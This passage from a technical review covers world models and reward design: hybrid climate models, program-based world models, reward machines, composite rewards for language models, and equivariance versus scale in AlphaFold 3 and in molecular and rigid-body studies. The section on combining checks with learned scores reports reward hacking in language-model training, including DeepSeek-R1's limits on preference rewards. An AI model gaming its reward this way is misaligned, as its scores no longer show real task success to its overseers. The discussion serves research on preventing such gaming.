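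Other hybrid climate models show that stability is still hard to predict from the design. *Crowdsourcing the Frontier* (2025) took networks from a competition and tested them inside a climate model. Most combinations of architecture and configuration ran without drift, but one architecture drifted catastrophically in the standard configuration and had the lowest temperature error in another. *No Epoch Like the Present* (2026) trained 336 models and found that their errors grew steadily as test conditions moved away from the training data, whatever the architecture. A solver protects only the part of the calculation it performs, so errors can still grow when the learned part has to extrapolate.

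A differentiable model's gradients are also useful after training. *Constructing Extreme Heatwave Storylines with Differentiable Climate Models* (2025) uses NeuralGCM's gradients to search for more extreme versions of the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave.

### World models written as programs

A language model can write the code instead of a person, working from a description of the environment and a record of what happened there. In *WorldCoder* (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024), the language model writes a Python function that takes a state and an action and returns the next state. The agent runs this function on its recorded experience and has the language model repair the code whenever a prediction is wrong. The agent also favors programs in which its goal is reachable, so that it has a plan to try and can learn from the failure if the plan doesn't work.

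On simple grid games and household tasks in a text-based simulator, this approach needed far less experience than deep reinforcement learning. The language model has already learned that keys usually open doors, so one or two observations can be enough to determine the details. Once the rule is in the program, it applies to every room, including those the agent hasn't seen.

The method assumes a deterministic world. If a robot's grip slips once in a hundred attempts, the record contains two different results for the same state and action, and no deterministic function can return both. The repair loop would keep rejecting a program that is nearly right, or add a spurious special case to explain the slip.

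Piriyakulkij and colleagues (2025) address this in *PoE-World* by combining many short programs, each of which gives probabilities for some part of the next state. The combined model multiplies them:

P(s′ | s, a) ∝ p₁(s′ | s, a)^w₁ × p₂(s′ | s, a)^w₂ × …

Suppose a ball near a wall will end up on either the left or the right. A program for steady motion assigns these outcomes probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and a program for bouncing assigns them 0.3 and 0.7. The weights, 1 for steady motion and 2 for bouncing, act as exponents, so the products are 0.8 × 0.3² = 0.072 for left and 0.2 × 0.7² = 0.098 for right, which become 0.42 and 0.58 after rescaling. Training fits the weights to the observations, so a bad rule loses influence without anyone repairing it. The researchers learned models of two Atari games, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, from short demonstrations.

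Those models received lists of objects and their positions rather than the raw screen, which is the main limit on program world models today. Rules about balls and walls, like the laws of physics, don't apply directly to pixels, so another system must find the objects first. In a real kitchen, that would be a learned vision system, and its errors would carry over into the predictions, as they do in Mao and Ruchkin's model. Cloth, liquids and crowds pose a further difficulty because few short programs describe them well.

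### Rewards as small automata

Rewards can also be code. In the instruction "fetch the coffee, then reach the office, and never spill", the order of events matters, so a formula about the current state isn't enough. *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte et al., 2018) handles such tasks with a reward machine, an automaton that tracks progress and outputs rewards.

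| Current stage | Event | Next stage | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee yet | Reaches the coffee machine | Carrying coffee | 0 |
| No coffee yet | Reaches the office | No coffee yet | 0 |
| Carrying coffee | Reaches the office | Finished | 1 |
| Either of these | Spills | Failed | 0 |

The episode ends at "Finished" or "Failed". A robot that visits the office, then the coffee machine, then the office again earns rewards of 0, 0 and 1. If it spills the coffee on the way back, it earns nothing.

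The agent receives the current stage along with its usual observations, so the reward again depends only on its current input. Because the rules are explicit, training can also reuse experience. When the robot walks into the office without coffee, the software can work out what reward the same step would have earned if the robot had been carrying coffee, and use that to improve its behaviour for the stage where it has coffee.

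The "never spill" rule still does not guarantee that the agent will never spill. The automaton only withholds the reward after a spill, so an agent that maximises its average reward may risk a spill if the safer route often runs out of time. The automaton also depends on a detector to report events. If a camera-based detector misses a puddle, the automaton will give the full reward despite the spill.

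### Combining checks with a learned score

For language models, the coded part of a reward is usually a check on the answer, such as running unit tests on a program or comparing a number with a known solution. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) surveys the trade-offs. Such checks give a clear result without costly human judgement, but they need a known answer or a precise specification, and many give feedback only at the end of a long chain of reasoning. A learned reward model can score individual steps, as well as answers to questions that have no reference answer, but many of these models become less reliable when the subject, difficulty or format of the reasoning changes.

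The easiest way to combine several signals is to add them up. Bin Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, did this for multiple-choice medical questions:

reward = w₁ × answer score − w₂ × early-answer penalty − w₃ × format penalty

The answer score is 1 for a correct answer in the right format, 0 for a wrong answer in the right format and −1 for a wrong answer in the wrong format. The published formula gives no value for a correct answer in the wrong format. The early-answer penalty applies when the section reserved for reasoning closely resembles phrases such as "the correct answer is", and the format penalty applies when the model writes too much before that section. The paper reports less reward hacking and better-formatted reasoning, with good accuracy. The reward contains no model of human preferences, though the early-answer penalty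 uses a pretrained network to compare sentences.

If a reward adds a learned score to the result of a coded check, a high learned score can outweigh a failed check. Penalties in a training loss have the same problem. Suppose a learned model gives two answers quality scores of 0.2 and 0.9, and passing a correctness check adds 0.5. If only the first answer passes, the totals are 0.7 and 0.9, so training favours the answer that failed. To prevent this, the code can act as a gate and give every failed answer the minimum reward. But if all the answers to a hard question fail, they get the same reward and provide no training signal.

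*Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao et al., 2025) uses both a check and a reward model, rescaling the learned scores separately for answers that pass the check and answers that fail. If failed answers receive rewards from 0 to 0.4 and passing answers from 0.6 to 1, the reward model can rank answers within each group but can't rank a failed answer above a passing one. On mathematical problems, this worked better than either the check or the reward model alone. However, it makes the checker's mistakes more harmful, because a correct answer that is wrongly rejected stays below every passing answer, however highly the reward model rates it.

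To train the reasoning model in *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) used rules to score answers to mathematics and programming questions, and learned reward models to score answers to open-ended ones. In the final stage of reinforcement learning, the company used the preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because it found that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking. Liu and colleagues report that reward models that score each reasoning step often help to select the best of several finished answers. However, using these models in reinforcement learning can lead to severe reward hacking, and rewards based only on the outcome sometimes work better.

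## Leaving the rules to data and scale

Almost every method so far requires a person to state a rule and write software to enforce it. Supporters of scale think that effort usually achieves more when it goes into more data, larger models and more compute. *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, 2025) traces this view to Richard Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, though it disputes the view for symmetry. In the paper's summary of the view, methods with hand-built structure often do worse in the long run because large models learn the same structure on their own.

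Part of the case for leaving the rules to data and scale is that transformers, the standard architecture behind language models, suit current hardware. They mostly multiply large, dense matrices, which graphics processors do very quickly. Equivariant layers tend to use many smaller, specialised operations. Lippmann and Hamprecht, whose tutorial is broadly favourable to equivariance, acknowledge that this causes substantial runtime overheads. They add that training recipes for equivariant models are less standardised, and that several research groups have found these models hard to train at scale.

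The rule may also be slightly wrong. Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* that exact equivariance is too restrictive when noise or discretisation makes a symmetry only approximate. An ordinary network can learn the deviation from the data, but a constrained one cannot, just as the Hamiltonian network could not represent friction. Most of what a world model needs to learn also has no convenient formula. If the model must learn all of that from data anyway, supporters of scale see little reason to treat the few rules with formulas differently.

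Some early measurements favour this view. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) found that model size, the amount of data and the training recipe can affect how well a network learns a symmetry more than its architecture does. Even networks designed to be equivariant broke the symmetry, which the paper attributes mainly to aliasing, the distortion caused by sampling a signal too coarsely. However, every class of model was less equivariant on test and out-of-distribution data than on its training data.

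### Teaching a symmetry through transformed examples

Data augmentation trains an ordinary model on transformed copies of its data. To teach a model about rotation, the software rotates each scene by a random angle every time it comes up in training and rotates the correct output by the same angle. For a reward model that reads two essays together, the transformed copy reverses the order of the essays and switches the label to match.

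This works with any architecture, but the model learns the symmetry only approximately, because training covers a finite number of transformations. It also doesn't leave everything to the data, since someone still has to know the symmetry and how it changes the correct answer. The rule must also turn one correct example into another, and many rules don't. Knowing that density is positive, for instance, doesn't help generate new training examples.

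Enforcing even a correct symmetry can reduce accuracy. Augmentation and equivariant layers both treat all orientations alike, but real data often have a preferred one. In *To Augment or Not to Augment?*, Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025) measured this preference by training a classifier to tell original samples from randomly rotated ones. If a dataset has no preferred orientation, the classifier can do no better than 50 per cent. They found that orientations in several standard collections of molecules and 3D shapes were far from uniformly distributed.

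Rotating training data can remove information that a model could have used. For example, a 6 turned upside down looks much like a 9. Lawrence and colleagues prove for a form of linear regression that augmentation can increase the error even when the correct label never depends on orientation. This can happen when a feature that does depend on orientation is strongly correlated with the features that determine the label. In their experiments, the effect varied by dataset, and equivariant methods still helped on some datasets with strong preferred orientations. Relying on orientation is also fragile, since a model that has only seen upright mugs may fail on one lying on its side.

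### AlphaFold 3 without built-in symmetry

The best-known system to drop built-in equivariance is AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs released in 2024 to predict the 3D structure of proteins and the molecules that bind to them. AlphaFold 2 gave each amino acid in a protein its own coordinate frame, described its side chain by angles, and needed carefully tuned penalties to discourage chemically implausible structures. AlphaFold 3 predicts the coordinates of every atom directly. It has no equivariant layers and uses no such penalties in training, relying instead on random rotations and shifts of the training structures.

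In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) give practical reasons for the change. They had removed most of the special structure from the corresponding part of AlphaFold 2, and accuracy fell only modestly. Frames and angles designed for amino acids were also awkward to extend to DNA, drugs and ions.

AlphaFold 3 is a diffusion model. During training, random noise is added to the atoms' positions in a known structure, and the network learns to recover the original. This requires accurate bond lengths and angles when there is little noise, and the right overall arrangement when there is a lot. To make a prediction, the model starts from random positions and removes noise in steps.

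This also explains why the model can work without the penalties. Suppose an atom is 1.5 units from the atom it is bonded to, and is equally likely to be on the left or the right. A network that minimises squared error will predict the average of the two positions, which gives an impossible bond length of zero. A diffusion model samples one of the two positions, so the bond has the right length even though its direction is uncertain.

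AlphaFold 3 outperformed strong specialised methods in all but one of the categories tested, which is good evidence that a model can reach this accuracy without built-in equivariance. It doesn't show that removing equivariance helped, because much of the architecture and training changed at the same time.

AlphaFold 3 still breaks basic rules of chemistry. Some molecules exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, and the model predicted the wrong form in 4.4 per cent of cases on a benchmark of proteins with bound molecules. This happened even though its input included a reference structure with the correct handedness, and the researchers generated 25 predictions per case and heavily penalised any with the wrong handedness. In some predictions atoms overlap, and occasionally whole chains do. The model also predicts plausible but false structure in regions that have no fixed shape. Abramson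 and colleagues greatly reduced this last problem by adding predictions from an earlier version of AlphaFold to the training data.

Rotational equivariance would not have prevented these errors, since an equivariant model can produce the same wrong molecule in every orientation. The errors break rules of chemistry, and AlphaFold 3 now uses some of these rules to choose among its finished predictions. If all 25 candidates have the wrong handedness, however, the chosen one will too. The design has still been influential, and Santos-Escriche and colleagues list four later models that also moved from built-in equivariance to augmentation.

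### Rigid bodies at a thousandfold range of compute

*Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) tests whether built-in symmetry becomes less useful as models grow, which a single system can't show. It compares a standard transformer with one that is equivariant to rotations, reflections and shifts, each trained at many sizes. Both received the positions of 3 to 10 colliding objects at two moments and had to predict their positions at a third. The training data came from 400,000 simulated scenes, and the direction of gravity was an input so that it could rotate with the scene.

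With practically unlimited data, the lowest loss for a training budget of C arithmetic operations followed a power law for each model:

standard transformer: loss = 1.03 / C^0.268

equivariant transformer: loss = 0.14 / C^0.236

From 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ operations, the equivariant model's loss was about half the standard model's. The loss is a squared distance, so the equivariant model's position errors were about 1.4 times smaller. The standard model would need roughly 13 times the compute to halve its loss. The two models' scaling exponents are close enough that the difference may be due to chance, so the gap shows no clear sign of closing or widening.

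The result differed when data were limited. The researchers fixed the compute budget at 10¹⁸ operations and reduced the number of distinct training examples, so the models saw each one more often. The equivariant model's advantage grew considerably, but augmentation removed it when training repeated the data thousands of times. Augmentation made no difference when each example appeared only once. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh summarise the study as showing that augmented models catch up given enough compute. More precisely, augmentation made up for a shortage of data, but the equivariant model still had a lower loss for the same compute when data were plentiful.

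Operation counts may overstate the equivariant model's efficiency. Brehmer and colleagues report that two models with the same nominal operation count could differ in training time by as much as a factor of ten, partly because the equivariant one ran many small operations that used the hardware poorly. A difference that large would cancel most of a 13-fold saving. Better software could reduce the overhead, but supporters of scale are right that it slows training today.

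The standard transformer also had built-in rules. Both models treated the parts of the scene as an unordered set, and both moved each object as a single rigid piece, so no prediction could bend or stretch it. In early tests, enforcing rigidity performed substantially better than predicting the corners of each object separately. The experiment therefore compares two partly constrained models and provides little evidence about one that has to learn everything from data.

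### Molecules, where the gap widens

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh reached a stronger conclusion using 34 million samples of molecular data. Their models predict a molecule's energy and the force on each atom, which would otherwise require slow quantum-mechanical calculations. The models predict the forces directly instead of deriving them from the energy, which takes less compute but does not guarantee that the forces and energy are consistent.

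The researchers compared four architectures and fitted a power law to the lowest loss each reached at a given amount of compute. The last two columns are calculated from the exponents, assuming the power laws hold over the whole range.

| Architecture | Exponent | Loss after 100 times the compute | Compute needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.142 | 0.52 of the original | 132 times |
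| Equivariant, using vectors | 0.173 | 0.45 | 55 times |
| Invariant, using distances and angles | 0.255 | 0.31 | 15 times |
| Equivariant, using higher-order geometric quantities | 0.403 | 0.16 | 6 times |

In the rigid-body study, built-in symmetry lowered the loss by a roughly constant factor. Here the advantage grows with scale, the opposite of what *The Bitter Lesson* would suggest. The architectures ranked the same when compared by training time in GPU-hours, so poor use of the hardware didn't cancel the benefit.

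They also tried to teach the symmetry to the unconstrained model with a penalty. For each molecule, they added five randomly rotated copies during training and penalised errors on them. Each training step then took about six times as much compute, and the compute exponent did not change. At equal compute, the loss would therefore be nearly 30 per cent higher with the penalty than without it.

This is limited evidence against penalties in general. The penalty compares each prediction with the correctly rotated answer, which makes it a form of augmentation, and augmentation helps little when models see each molecule only once, as they did here. Penalising disagreement between the model's own predictions for two orientations would be a different test. The researchers also tried a penalty based on very small rotations but couldn't get training to run stably.

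Another experiment used only 1 per cent of the data, repeated 100 times. Without augmentation, the unconstrained model eventually overfitted and stopped following the power law. With augmentation, it followed the power law again, with an exponent of about 0.14, as if it had been receiving new data. The gap to the best equivariant model still grew with compute. In both studies, augmentation substituted for data but did not make an unconstrained model as compute-efficient as an equivariant one.

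### Why the two studies differ

Both studies also fitted the loss as a function of model size N and the amount of training data D:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β

The loss falls faster with model size when α is larger, and faster with data when β is larger. Reaching a given loss L takes a model size N proportional to L^(−1/α) and an amount of data D proportional to L^(−1/β). Compute is proportional to N × D, so its exponent γ satisfies 1/γ = 1/α + 1/β.

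| Model | α (size) | β (data) | γ (compute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid bodies, standard | 0.909 | 0.379 | 0.268 |
| Rigid bodies, equivariant | 0.348 | 0.734 | 0.236 |
| Molecules, unconstrained | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.146 |
| Molecules, highest-order equivariant | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.392 |

The γ values for molecules come from this second method, so they differ slightly from those in the previous table. In both studies, β is about twice as large for the equivariant model, so the researchers agree that symmetry makes data more useful. They disagree about α, because enlarging the equivariant model brought diminishing returns on rigid bodies but unusually good returns on molecules.

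To explain their result, Brehmer and colleagues suggest that an equivariant transformer can represent free flight and gravity with very few parameters, so even a small one performs well. They suggest that reducing the loss further requires detecting collisions precisely, for which the special geometric operations are less useful. If this explanation is right, a symmetry's benefit at scale depends on whether it simplifies the hard part of the task.

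The architectures in the molecular comparison also differ in more than symmetry, which is a serious confound. The third uses only distances and angles, which do not change under rotation, but it combines information from four atoms at a time while the others combine two. It scales better than the equivariant model with vectors, and the extra atoms are a likely reason. Raising the highest order of geometric quantity from 2 to 4 in the best architecture also improved its exponent. Both versions respect rotation exactly, so the improvement must come from the richer geometric description. The exponents therefore reflect how well each architecture represents geometry, and symmetry is only part of that.

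Supporters of scale would also have chosen a different unconstrained model for the comparison. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh left out standard transformers because training became unstable at larger sizes. The unconstrained network they used instead got worse as they added layers, while the equivariant ones improved up to a depth of 12 to 16 layers. They did not test pretraining on noisy structures, which other groups have used to strengthen unconstrained models.

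Both studies are small by industrial standards. Each molecular model had to fit on one GPU with 40 gigabytes of memory, and the rigid-body experiments used at most about a millionth of the compute that the largest language models used in 2024. Power laws fitted in these ranges may not hold far beyond them, and neither study shows which approach would perform better at the largest scales. But in both studies the benefit of a built-in symmetry persisted over the whole range tested, which undermines the claim that it disappears once data and compute are plentiful.

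### How much data a symmetry is worth

In theory, a model with an exact symmetry of n transformations built in should need about 1/n as many examples, because it treats the n transformed copies of an example as one. Adly (2026) tested this in *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate* on a small artificial task. The inputs are points in a flat ring, and the labels alternate around it in a pattern that repeats every 360/n degrees. The equivariant model runs a small network on all n rotated copies of a point and averages the outputs.

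With 12 rotations, the equivariant model reached 80 per cent accuracy from 400 examples, while an unconstrained network needed 6,400. The ratio of 16 is reasonably close to the predicted 12, given that Adly only tried training sets that doubled in size at each step. However, in a repeat with new random seeds, the equivariant model needed 1,600 examples.

The estimate for all values of n is no more precise. If the theory is right, doubling n should double the saving, giving a slope of 1 on a logarithmic scale. Adly measured 1.28, but the more conservative confidence interval runs from −0.63 to 1.72 and so includes no benefit. A rerun with more closely spaced training sizes gave −0.82, with an even wider interval. Adly calls the study exploratory and the rerun the paper's most uncomfortable result.

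The comparison with augmentation shows that unequal computation at test time can mislead. In the main experiment, the equivariant model averaged over n rotated copies of each test point, while the augmented network processed only one and never reached 80 per cent accuracy for any n of 3 or more. When Adly applied the same averaging to the augmented network, its results were identical to the equivariant model's, because the two had become the same calculation.

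The failure without averaging is weak evidence about ordinary augmentation, which scores each rotated copy separately. Adly averaged the network's outputs over the copies before computing the training loss, so training never required the output for any single copy to be right. The exact match also holds only for models that average just their final output, and would not extend to networks with equivariant layers throughout. When Ngo and Ravanbakhsh averaged their unconstrained molecular model's outputs over rotated copies at test time, the loss fell by a constant factor but the exponent did not change, and adding more copies soon stopped helping.

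Adly's clearest finding is that a model with the wrong symmetry did worse than one with the correct symmetry. The wrong model averaged over the same number of copies but rotated them by 0.7 times the correct angle. With n = 4, for example, it used turns of 63 degrees instead of 90, which mixes points that have different labels. The abstract also claims that this model did worse than one with no constraint, but the confidence interval cited there is for the comparison with the correct symmetry. The estimate for the comparison with the unconstrained model also favors the unconstrained model, but it is too uncertain to confirm the claim.

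### How a transformer represents a rotation

Until recently, it was unclear how an ordinary transformer learns a symmetry from augmentation. Santos-Escriche and colleagues trained a very small, two-layer transformer to classify 3D shapes given as sets of points. They varied the type of transformation and the number of transformed copies of each shape.

Shifts, rotations, reflections and changes of scale took relatively few augmented copies to learn. On a dataset of everyday objects, combinations such as a rotation with a shift were harder. Transformations that change angles, such as stretching a shape in one direction, were hardest, and the transformer still handled them less well after many copies. Augmentation is therefore a better substitute for some built-in symmetries than for others.

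Rotations are easy partly because of how attention works. A transformer decides how much each point should influence another by computing a score, which for points x and y has the form

score = xᵀBy

where B is a learned matrix. If B is the identity matrix, the score is the ordinary dot product, which depends only on the lengths of the two vectors and the angle between them. For the points (1, 0) and (3, 4), it is 3. A quarter turn moves them to (0, 1) and (−4, 3), and the score is still 3. If B instead doubles the first coordinate, the score is 6 before the turn and 3 after it.

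Training on rotated copies can therefore make the scores insensitive to rotation by adjusting B. B doesn't have to be exactly proportional to the identity, because attention depends only on the differences between a point's scores. In a transformer trained with 16 rotated copies of each object, the attention pattern for new objects stayed almost the same when the researchers rotated them.

After training only on small transformations, the transformer also remained largely accurate on larger ones, although shifts were the hardest case. By contrast, the errors of the video models described earlier grew sharply at speeds outside the training range. A likely reason is that dot products give a transformer a simple way to represent rotation, while nothing in a video model's architecture makes constant velocity equally easy to represent. If so, how far a learned rule extends beyond the training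 data depends on whether the architecture happens to suit it, even when nobody has built the rule in.

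## Do constraints keep a model accurate where data are sparse or unfamiliar?

Kang and colleagues trained video models with no built-in laws of motion, which provide a baseline for judging constraints. For a ball moving at constant speed, velocity errors were about 36 times as large outside the training range as inside it, and more data did not close the gap. A model with 90 million parameters had an error of 0.433 in unfamiliar conditions after training on 30,000 videos, 0.328 after 300,000 and 0.358 after 3 million. The researchers describe this variation as random. A model with 456 million parameters did no better.

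Some unfamiliar inputs are much easier for a model than others. When the researchers left a narrow band of speeds out of the training data, the model filled most of the gap correctly. With a wide gap, the generated ball sped up or slowed down until it resembled the fast or slow balls in the training videos. For two colliding balls, errors stayed small if training examples surrounded the missing combination of speeds, but grew large beyond the outermost examples.

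Other mistakes suggest that the models imitate the most similar training video. A model trained only on fast balls, some moving left and some right, sometimes made a slow ball reverse direction. Another model, trained on red balls and blue squares, turned blue balls into squares and red squares into balls in all 1,400 test cases. The simple rules that a free ball keeps its velocity and an object keeps its shape would exclude both mistakes.

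The models did improve on new combinations of familiar objects, but that experiment increased the number of training videos and the number of combinations together, because each set of four objects contributed 100,000 videos.

| Object sets in training | Training videos | Implausible videos, familiar sets | Implausible videos, new sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 600,000 | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 3 million | 3% | 18% |
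| 60 | 6 million | 2% | 10% |

More videos of the same kind had not helped at unfamiliar speeds, so the improvement here probably comes mostly from covering more combinations. Model size also mattered. A smaller model trained on all 60 sets produced implausible videos 24 per cent of the time on new sets.

Newer and larger video models still make many physical errors. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) scored generated videos by how closely they matched films of real experiments, with 100 per cent set as the agreement between two takes of the same experiment. The best model at that time scored 29.5 per cent. On *Apple-π* (2026), a benchmark of ten mechanics tasks, the best video generator, Seedance 2.0, scored 0.473 out of 1. The two scales differ, so these scores can't show whether models have improved.

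The *Apple-π* score also depends partly on unusual instructions, such as fading the video to white and displaying the right formula. Three open models scored at most 0.027 on that task, but they also scored only 0.15 to 0.20 on generating the motion. The paper lists cases that combine several laws as a weakness, although two of the three models scored slightly higher on those cases than overall.

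Some evidence suggests that scale helps. In *YoCausal*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) played 1,232 real videos backwards and checked whether 13 open models treated the reversed versions as less likely. They also compared videos that show a clear cause and effect, such as a hammer breaking a vase, with videos that don't. Larger models tended to rank higher on the two measures combined, but people still did considerably better.

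None of these benchmarks repeats the moving-ball experiment at a larger scale. The training data for most large video models are unpublished, so nobody can say which test videos lie outside those data.

### The part of an error that a constraint can repair

Suppose the true levels in the two tanks are 2 and 8 litres, and a model trained on few such states predicts (6.5, 4.5). The squared error is 4.5² + 3.5² = 32.5. Projecting the prediction so that the levels sum to 10 gives (6, 4), which has a squared error of 4² + 4² = 32, a reduction of less than 2 per cent.

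For any linear constraint that the true values satisfy, Pythagoras' theorem splits the squared error into two parts:

squared error = squared distance to the constraint surface + squared error after projection

The first part is 0.5 here and depends only on the size of the violation. The second part, 32, lies along the line of points whose coordinates add up to 10, all of which satisfy the constraint equally well. If a model is badly wrong about an unfamiliar input but its violation is small, projection barely changes its prediction.

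The number of constraints matters for the same reason. If a model has n outputs with independent errors of equal size, enforcing k independent linear constraints removes on average k/n of the squared error. For the two tanks, that is half. The climate network with completion layers has 218 outputs and four conservation laws, so the fraction is below 2 per cent. Real errors are neither independent nor equal in size, so the true fraction could be higher or lower, but four equations can't determine 218 outputs.

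### Conservation laws in a warmer climate

Beucler, Pritchard and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Physically-consistent, Data-driven Models of Convection*, trained three networks on one simulated climate and tested them on another with a surface 4 degrees warmer. One network had no constraints, one had a penalty for breaking the conservation laws, and one had the laws built in. All three made extremely large errors in the tropics, where conditions went beyond the training data. For instance, they overestimated the rate at which convection moistens the air by a factor of five.

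Conservation does not rule out that kind of error. If convection really moves one unit of water from a low layer of air to a high one, a prediction that it moves five units also conserves water.

A model that almost perfectly conserves energy on familiar data can still be inaccurate on unfamiliar data. *Deep learning to represent sub-grid processes in climate models* (2018) describes a network that almost conserved energy although it was not constrained to do so. Beucler, Gentine and colleagues report in *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning* (2021) that the network worked well in climates 1 or 2 degrees warmer but made large errors at 4 degrees.

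Using physics to choose the network's inputs worked much better. Saturated air holds roughly 7 per cent more water vapour for each degree of warming. If it holds 15 grams per kilogram in a cold climate, it holds about 26 grams in one 8 degrees warmer. Air at 80 per cent relative humidity then contains 12 grams in the first climate and almost 21 in the second. A network trained in the colder climate has to extrapolate if it receives the amount in grams, but if it receives the relative humidity, it gets a familiar value of 0.8.

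In 2020, Beucler and colleagues rescaled both the inputs and the outputs in this way, which greatly reduced the errors. Some errors remained because convection reaches higher in a warmer atmosphere. In the later work, they rescaled three inputs, replacing the amount of water vapour with relative humidity, temperature with the buoyancy of a rising plume of air, and the heat carried by evaporation with a quantity that depends mainly on wind near the surface.

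The models were trained in a climate 4 degrees colder than the reference and tested in one 4 degrees warmer. The table gives mean squared errors on an ocean-covered planet.

| Model | Cold climate | Warm climate |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, ordinary inputs | 287 | 759 |
| Linear regression, rescaled inputs | 294 | 671 |
| Network, ordinary inputs | 172 | 2,167 |
| Network, rescaled inputs | 168 | 422 |
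| Network trained in the warm climate, ordinary inputs | 386 | 363 |

The ordinary network was much more accurate than linear regression in the climate it was trained on, but almost three times worse than linear regression in the warm climate. With rescaled inputs, the network's error still rose from 168 in the training climate to 422 in the warm one. But the warm climate is harder for any model to predict, and a network trained there had an error of 363. Compared with that network, unfamiliarity added only about 16 per cent to the error.

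This is strong evidence because Beucler and colleagues chose the rescalings by how well they worked in the reference climate and kept the warm climate for the final test. The rescaled networks also did better in about 95 per cent of comparisons when training included both climates.

The rescaling solved the problem it was designed for but was less useful elsewhere. When the researchers tested the cold-trained models on a planet with continents, the error was 1,098 with ordinary inputs and 297 with rescaled ones, still worse than linear regression at 242. Adding two standard training techniques, dropout and batch normalisation, reduced the error with rescaled inputs to 224. With ordinary inputs, the same techniques had raised the error in the warm climate to 3,225. All of these tests compare single predictions with stored data, so they don't establish that a climate model containing the network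 would stay stable.

Rescaling assumes that air at 80 per cent humidity behaves in much the same way in the new, warm climate as in the old, cold one, so examples from the old climate are evidence about the new one. A conservation law restricts each prediction separately and doesn't relate the two climates.

### Predicting further ahead than the training data

Long rollouts also put a model in unfamiliar conditions, because its own errors carry it into states that its training data don't cover. *Physically Native World Models* (2026) argues that models without physical assumptions need large amounts of data and remain vulnerable to these errors, and proposes Hamiltonian structure as a remedy.

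Gruver and colleagues traced most of the advantage of Hamiltonian models to the simple relation between position and velocity. They also tested the rest of the Hamiltonian structure separately by training ordinary networks with a penalty for departing from Hamiltonian motion, then scoring them on rollouts 20 times as long as those in training. Even at the best penalty weight, the benefit was negligible. In some cases, networks that followed the structure more closely made worse predictions.

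Even when a model conserves energy, other parts of a long prediction can be wrong. Gruver and colleagues prove that, with or without Hamiltonian structure, the energy error grows at most in proportion to time if the error in the predicted rates of change stays below a fixed size and the system stays within a bounded range of states. The error in the state itself, however, can grow exponentially. If small errors grow by a factor of e (about 2.7) every second, a position error of 0.001 reaches about 1.1 after seven seconds. A predicted pendulum can therefore have almost the right energy and still be in the wrong place.

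Gruver and colleagues found that a Hamiltonian network did worse than an ordinary one on every simulated robot they tested. They used MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which robots gain energy from their motors and lose it in contact with the ground. They trained each model on 40,000 short sequences and tested it on rollouts of 200 steps. The Hamiltonian network could in principle have represented the motion, but it had difficulty fitting even the training data. An ordinary network with only the position–velocity relation built in did significantly better than both. That relation still holds with motors, friction and collisions, which helps explain why the weaker constraint was more useful.

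Physics-informed networks may become inaccurate at times beyond those covered in training, because their penalty applies only at the collocation points. If the last of these is at time 1, the network could follow the convection equation perfectly until then and flatten the wave afterwards, with no change in its training loss. Developers can add collocation points at later times without new measurements, so the limit is the computation needed for training. But they must add these points before the network is used, and Wei, Ooi and colleagues point out in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Neural Physics Solvers* (2026) that standard physics-informed networks need substantial retraining for each new scenario.

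### Correct, incorrect and extrinsic symmetry

A symmetry links unfamiliar inputs to familiar ones, but whether that helps depends on what happens when it transforms an input from the training data. If the transformed input also occurs in the data, the symmetry is correct at the original input when its rule gives the right output for the transformed one, and incorrect when it gives the wrong output. If the transformed input never occurs in the data, the symmetry is extrinsic at the original input.

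Suppose a model that predicts how pucks slide when a robot pushes them assumes rotational symmetry. The symmetry is correct on a level table with pushes recorded in every direction. It is incorrect on a sloping table, because a puck pushed uphill slows down sooner than one pushed downhill. If the robot only pushed north, the symmetry is extrinsic, because the rotated pushes are missing from the data.

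The extrinsic case matters most for unfamiliar inputs. Let f be the model, y the true outcome and R a rotation. If both the model and the world respect the symmetry, then

‖f(Rx) − y(Rx)‖ = ‖R f(x) − R y(x)‖ = ‖f(x) − y(x)‖

because rotating two points does not change the distance between them. The error for a push to the east is therefore exactly the same as for the matching push to the north, even if the training data contain no pushes to the east.

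*Certified World Models* (2026) confirms this in two simulated pushing tasks, using models trained on a limited range of orientations. The equivariant model's error was the same at new orientations as at familiar ones (a ratio of exactly 1.000). An unconstrained model's error grew by a factor of 2 to 4 over ten steps on PushT, where the robot pushes a T-shaped block. On FetchPush, which has a three-dimensional arm and a state of 25 numbers, the error after a single step grew by a factor of 211 to 1,445.

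A ratio of 1.000 means that the error stays the same, but the error could still be large. A model that always predicts no movement would also have a ratio of 1.000. The paper claims no advantage at familiar orientations, where the unconstrained model on FetchPush was often as good or better. When the models controlled the robot, the benefit depended on the task. If the robot had to push the block into a particular position and angle, the equivariant controller kept its performance at new orientations, while the unconstrained one got worse. If only the position mattered, the two tied.

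These ratios measure the value of knowing the symmetry more than that of building it into the model. The unconstrained model had to extrapolate to new orientations, but training it on rotated copies of the data would have made those orientations familiar.

Extrinsic symmetry can also cause errors that the training data don't reveal. Suppose the table slopes down to the north and every recorded push goes north. A rotationally symmetric model can fit these data perfectly, but it will predict that a puck pushed south slides just as far as one pushed north. Held-out examples from the same recordings wouldn't expose the mistake, so someone has to know from other sources whether the symmetry is true. Adly's experiment with the wrong rotation angle was easier to diagnose because the rotated points landed among training examples with different labels.

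### When measurements are few

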